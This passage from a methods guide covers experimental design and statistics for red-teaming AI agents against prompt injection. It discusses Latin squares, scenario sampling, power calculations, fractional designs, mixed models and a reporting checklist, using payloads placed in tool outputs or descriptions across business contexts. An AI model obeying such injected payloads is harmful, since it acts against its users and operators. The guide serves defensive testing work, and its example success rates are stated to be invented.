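A team with few attackers may need each of them to work in every context. Skill then cancels out, but attackers learn from one context to the next, so order matters. A Latin square balances it:

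| Attackers | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Coding | Customer service | Office | Finance |
| Group B | Customer service | Finance | Coding | Office |
| Group C | Finance | Office | Customer service | Coding |
| Group D | Office | Coding | Finance | Customer service |

Every group attacks every context once, and every context appears once each week. In this square, each context also comes immediately after each of the others exactly once, which helps if practice in coding is unusually useful for the next context. The square covers only 16 of the 64 combinations of group, week and context, so an interaction between group and week can look like an effect of context. If Group A improves much faster than the others, finance will look more vulnerable because Group A attacks it last.

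After the campaigns, the team can take the same number of successful payloads from each of the four contexts and run every payload in all four. The campaigns estimate how well attackers do when they adapt to a context, and the reruns show how changing the context affects a given payload's success.

### Why rerunning scenarios has limits

The company wants a conclusion about coding and finance work in general, but the team tests only a sample of scenarios. Psychologists have made mistakes in generalising from samples of test materials for decades. In *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Clark (1973) criticised language researchers who tested a few words on many people and then drew conclusions about language in general. Their statistics allowed for the choice of people but not the choice of words.

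Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, showed that ignoring variation across either participants or stimuli can seriously bias an analysis, and proposed mixed models that include both. A later review by Judd and colleagues cites a meta-analysis in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 stimuli. With so few stimuli, adding participants increases the chance of detecting a real effect only up to a ceiling, which can be far below 100%.

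For a red team, the items are scenarios. Each scenario is nested in one context, meaning that it appears there and nowhere else, so a context with a few easy scenarios looks vulnerable however often the team reruns them. With $J$ scenarios per context, $m$ runs of each and a correlation of $\rho$ between runs of the same scenario, the standard error of the difference between two contexts is:

$$\text{SE} = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{J}\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)}$$

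Here $s$ is the standard deviation of a single result, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for a success rate of $p$. Raising $m$ shrinks only the last term, while raising $J$ shrinks everything. At a success rate of 30%, these are the smallest gaps that a study has an 80% chance of detecting:

| Scenarios per context | Runs of each | Runs per context | Smallest gap, $\rho=0.5$ | Smallest gap, $\rho=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
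| 10 | 8 | 80 | 43 points | 26 points |
| 10 | 80 | 800 | 41 points | 19 points |
| 40 | 8 | 320 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 100 | 8 | 800 | 14 points | 8 points |

With a correlation of 0.5, running ten scenarios ten times as often reduces the smallest detectable gap by only two points. Spreading the same 800 runs across 100 scenarios reduces it to 14 points. The figures for ten scenarios are slightly optimistic because they include no correction for the small number of scenarios.

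Matching helps if the scenarios in a set are similarly difficult. If the sets account for half of the variation between scenarios, the smallest detectable gap with 40 scenarios falls from 22 points to 16. Someone who repeats the study should build new scenarios. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* makes the same recommendation for psychology experiments, and adds that the new sample often needs to be larger.

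### Sample sizes for main effects and interactions

The number of runs also depends on whether the team wants to estimate an average difference between contexts or an interaction. For example, a balanced two-by-two design could cross two contexts, coding and finance, with two placements and divide $N$ independent runs equally among the four cells. The derivation follows *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2018).

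The main effect of context compares the average of $N/2$ coding runs with the average of $N/2$ finance runs. Each average has a variance of $s^2/(N/2)$, so the standard error of the difference is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{N/2}+\frac{s^2}{N/2}} = \frac{2s}{\sqrt N}$$

The interaction is the gap between coding and finance for tool outputs minus the same gap for tool descriptions. It combines four averages of $N/4$ runs each, so its standard error is twice as large:

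$$\sqrt{4\times\frac{s^2}{N/4}} = \frac{4s}{\sqrt N}$$

Power is the chance that a study finds a statistically significant result when an effect of a given size exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, the effect has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. At a success rate of 30%, $s$ is about 0.458. To detect an effect of 10 points, the team therefore needs:

$$N_{\text{main}} = \left(\frac{2.8\times 2\times 0.458}{0.10}\right)^2 \approx 660 \qquad N_{\text{interaction}} = \left(\frac{2.8\times 4\times 0.458}{0.10}\right)^2 \approx 2{,}630$$

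With four runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, which gives these totals:

| Effect to detect | Independent runs | With a design effect of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect of 10 points | 660 | 1,650 |
| Interaction of 20 points | 660 | 1,650 |
| Interaction of 10 points | 2,630 | 6,600 |
| Interaction of 5 points | 10,500 | 26,300 |

Detecting an interaction half the size of the main effect takes 16 times as many runs as detecting the main effect. The interaction's standard error is twice as large, which requires four times as many runs, and its half-sized effect requires four times as many again. A study with 80% power for the main effect has only about 10% power for such an interaction. If the interaction does reach significance, its estimate will on average be more than three times too large.

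Whether interactions are usually that small is open to dispute. *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, from the research unit MRC CBU, argues that experiments can in principle detect interactions as easily as main effects. Gelman agrees, in a 2023 explanation of the rule, that the factor of 16 depends on the assumed effect sizes. If coding is 20 points more vulnerable than finance for one placement and equally vulnerable for the other, the main effect is 10 points, the interaction is 20, and detecting either takes 660 independent runs. Attack studies have found large interactions, such as the 56-point one between task and payload type in Watson and colleagues' data, so a red team has some reason to hope for an interaction that takes fewer runs to detect, but it shouldn't count on one when setting a budget.

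A design effect of 2.5 is only a planning figure. The company's study has eight runs per scenario, so with the same correlation its design effect for comparing contexts would be 4.5. For comparing placements, the design effect can be well below 2.5, because every scenario appears with both placements and its overall difficulty cancels out. The totals also cover only two contexts, and four would need twice as many runs to give each pair the same precision.

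### Leaving out cells

A study with many factors can have too many cells to build. Adding five models and two sets of safeguards to the example would turn 32 cells into 320. A fractional factorial design runs only a chosen subset of the cells. *Key nutritional factors and interactions during larval development of pikeperch*, a fish-farming study, tested eight nutrients at two levels each with 16 diets instead of 256.

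Every fraction makes some effects indistinguishable from others. Suppose a red team has two contexts, two placements and two styles of payload, and runs only four of the eight cells. These success rates are invented:

| Context | Placement | Payload style | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Tool output | Subtle | 40% |
| Coding | Tool description | Blunt | 40% |
| Finance | Tool output | Blunt | 20% |
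| Finance | Tool description | Subtle | 20% |

In this design, the main effect of context is completely confounded with the interaction between placement and style, even though each context appears once with each placement and each style. Coding seems 20 points more vulnerable, but the same results would appear if context made no difference, subtle payloads worked better in tool outputs, and blunt ones worked better in tool descriptions. *The Role of Machine Learning and Design of Experiments*, a review of methods in biomaterials research, considers fractional designs appropriate only if interactions are negligible compared with main effects, but that is a poor assumption for prompt injection.

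Larger fractions are safer. The fish experiment could separate the main effects from one another and from every two-nutrient interaction, but it couldn't separate all of those interactions from each other, since 16 diets allow only 15 independent comparisons and there are 28 pairs of nutrients. When the factors have different numbers of levels, software can choose the cells. *Emotional expression in music* used an algorithm to do this, cutting down a design with 14,400 combinations while keeping the levels and pairs of levels roughly balanced.

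Dropping cells saves the work of building them, but it doesn't reduce the number of runs needed to detect a main effect, because in a full factorial design every run is used to estimate every main effect. The company can build all 32 cells from the same 160 scenarios, so it has no reason to drop any.

Some cells may be impossible, for example if the real customer-service agent can't alter records. The team could add a tool for this, but it would then be testing an agent that the company doesn't use. It could instead compare all four contexts on the remaining three goals, or the other three contexts on all four goals. Both results would be valid if the team states which goals and contexts each one covers. For total risk, the impossible attack counts as a success rate of zero.

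### The analysis

The team begins the analysis by reporting how many of the 40 planned runs were completed in each of the 32 cells. Crashes, blocked requests and runs that hit a time limit can leave cells with unequal numbers of completed runs, and these problems may be more common in one context. The team decides in advance how to count the affected runs. Zhao and Lin excluded 174 legitimate runs because the simulated company had no answer to the agent's questions. Counting those runs as failures would have lowered some models' success rates on matched pairs by up to 7.7 percentage points.

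Next come the differences in success rates, first for each goal and placement and then averaged with the planned weights. Suppose the team gets these invented results, averaged over the four goals:

| Context | Tool output | Tool description | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 42% | 24% | 33% |
| Finance | 24% | 20% | 22% |
| Difference | +18 points | +4 points | +11 points |

Each placement's rate comes from 160 runs across 40 scenarios. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.5 and matching hasn't helped, the interval for the average difference is about −3 to +25 points. The interaction is 18 − 4 = 14 points, with an interval of about +4 to +24.

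Here the interaction is clearer than the main effect of context, although the reverse is usually true. A hard scenario lowers the success rate for both placements, so it hardly affects the difference between them, but it does affect the comparison between contexts. The interval for the interaction would be wider if the effect of placement varied between scenarios. From these results, the company could conclude that moving a payload into a tool's output helps attackers more in coding than in finance, but not that its coding agent is more vulnerable overall.

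In practice the team would calculate the intervals by resampling whole sets of scenarios, and would fit a mixed model as well:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + C_c + G_g + L_l + (CG)_{cg} + (CL)_{cl} + u_j + a_{jl} + v_w + b_{wc} + t_k$$

The terms $C$, $G$ and $L$ are the effects of context, goal and placement, and the pairs in brackets are interactions. The rest are random effects. Scenario $j$ has its own difficulty, $u_j$, and its own response to placement, $a_{jl}$. Wording $w$ has its own strength, $v_w$, which can vary by context, $b_{wc}$, and $t_k$ covers anything shared by the scenarios in set $k$. In the notation of the statistical language R, this is:

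`success ~ context*goal + context*placement + (placement|scenario) + (context|wording) + (1|set)`

A model without a term for wordings would treat these 32 texts as the only ones of interest. Judd and colleagues generally recommend including every source of random variation that the design makes it possible to estimate. If the software can't fit the model, they suggest dropping complicated interactions that are unlikely to exist.

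Factor coding changes what the coefficients mean. If the software codes placement as 0 for tool outputs and 1 for tool descriptions, the coefficient for context measures the effect of context for tool outputs only. In this example, that corresponds to the 18-point gap, not the 11-point average. Coding the two placements as −0.5 and +0.5 gives the average effect on the model's log-odds scale. The team then converts the model's predictions back into differences in success rates.

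The team names its main comparisons, or planned contrasts, before seeing any results. Here it might compare coding with each of the other three contexts, and test whether placement has a different effect in coding than in each of them. With six tests, Holm's method requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.0083. The interaction between coding and finance, with a p-value of about 0.004, would pass if that was the smallest of the six. A test that has to meet this threshold with 80% power needs about 54% more runs than a single test at the 0.05 threshold. The team treats any other pattern in the 32 cells as a hypothesis to test in a later study.

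Finally, the team repeats the analysis to check whether its conclusions depend on a few choices. It leaves out each goal, each wording and each set of scenarios in turn, tries other plausible weights, corrects the judge's errors, and counts crashed runs both ways. One check isn't enough, as Zhao and Lin's results show. Leaving out the most error-prone model barely changed their estimate of the harm from missing evidence, but leaving out four privacy tasks removed most of the estimated harm.

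### A reporting checklist

Medical researchers have a standard for trials of this kind. Kahan, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Reporting of Factorial Randomized Trials*, ask authors to explain why they used a factorial design, identify the main comparisons, and report the estimated interaction and its precision for each one. A red-team report should also state:

- the estimand, including the unit counted, the weights, and which tools, data and instructions belong to each context
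- the model version, safeguards and dates of testing
- where the scenarios came from, how many there were per context, and how often the team ran each one
- how the team developed the payloads, with how much effort in each context, and how it kept development and test scenarios apart
- what it assigned at random, and the order of the runs
- the attack budget, and for adaptive attackers the number of campaigns
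- planned and completed runs in every cell, with reasons for any that are missing or impossible
- success rates with and without an attack, and how often the agent finished its ordinary task
- the judge's error rates in each context
- differences in success rates with intervals that allow for clustering by scenario
- which analyses the team planned in advance, and what it changed afterwards
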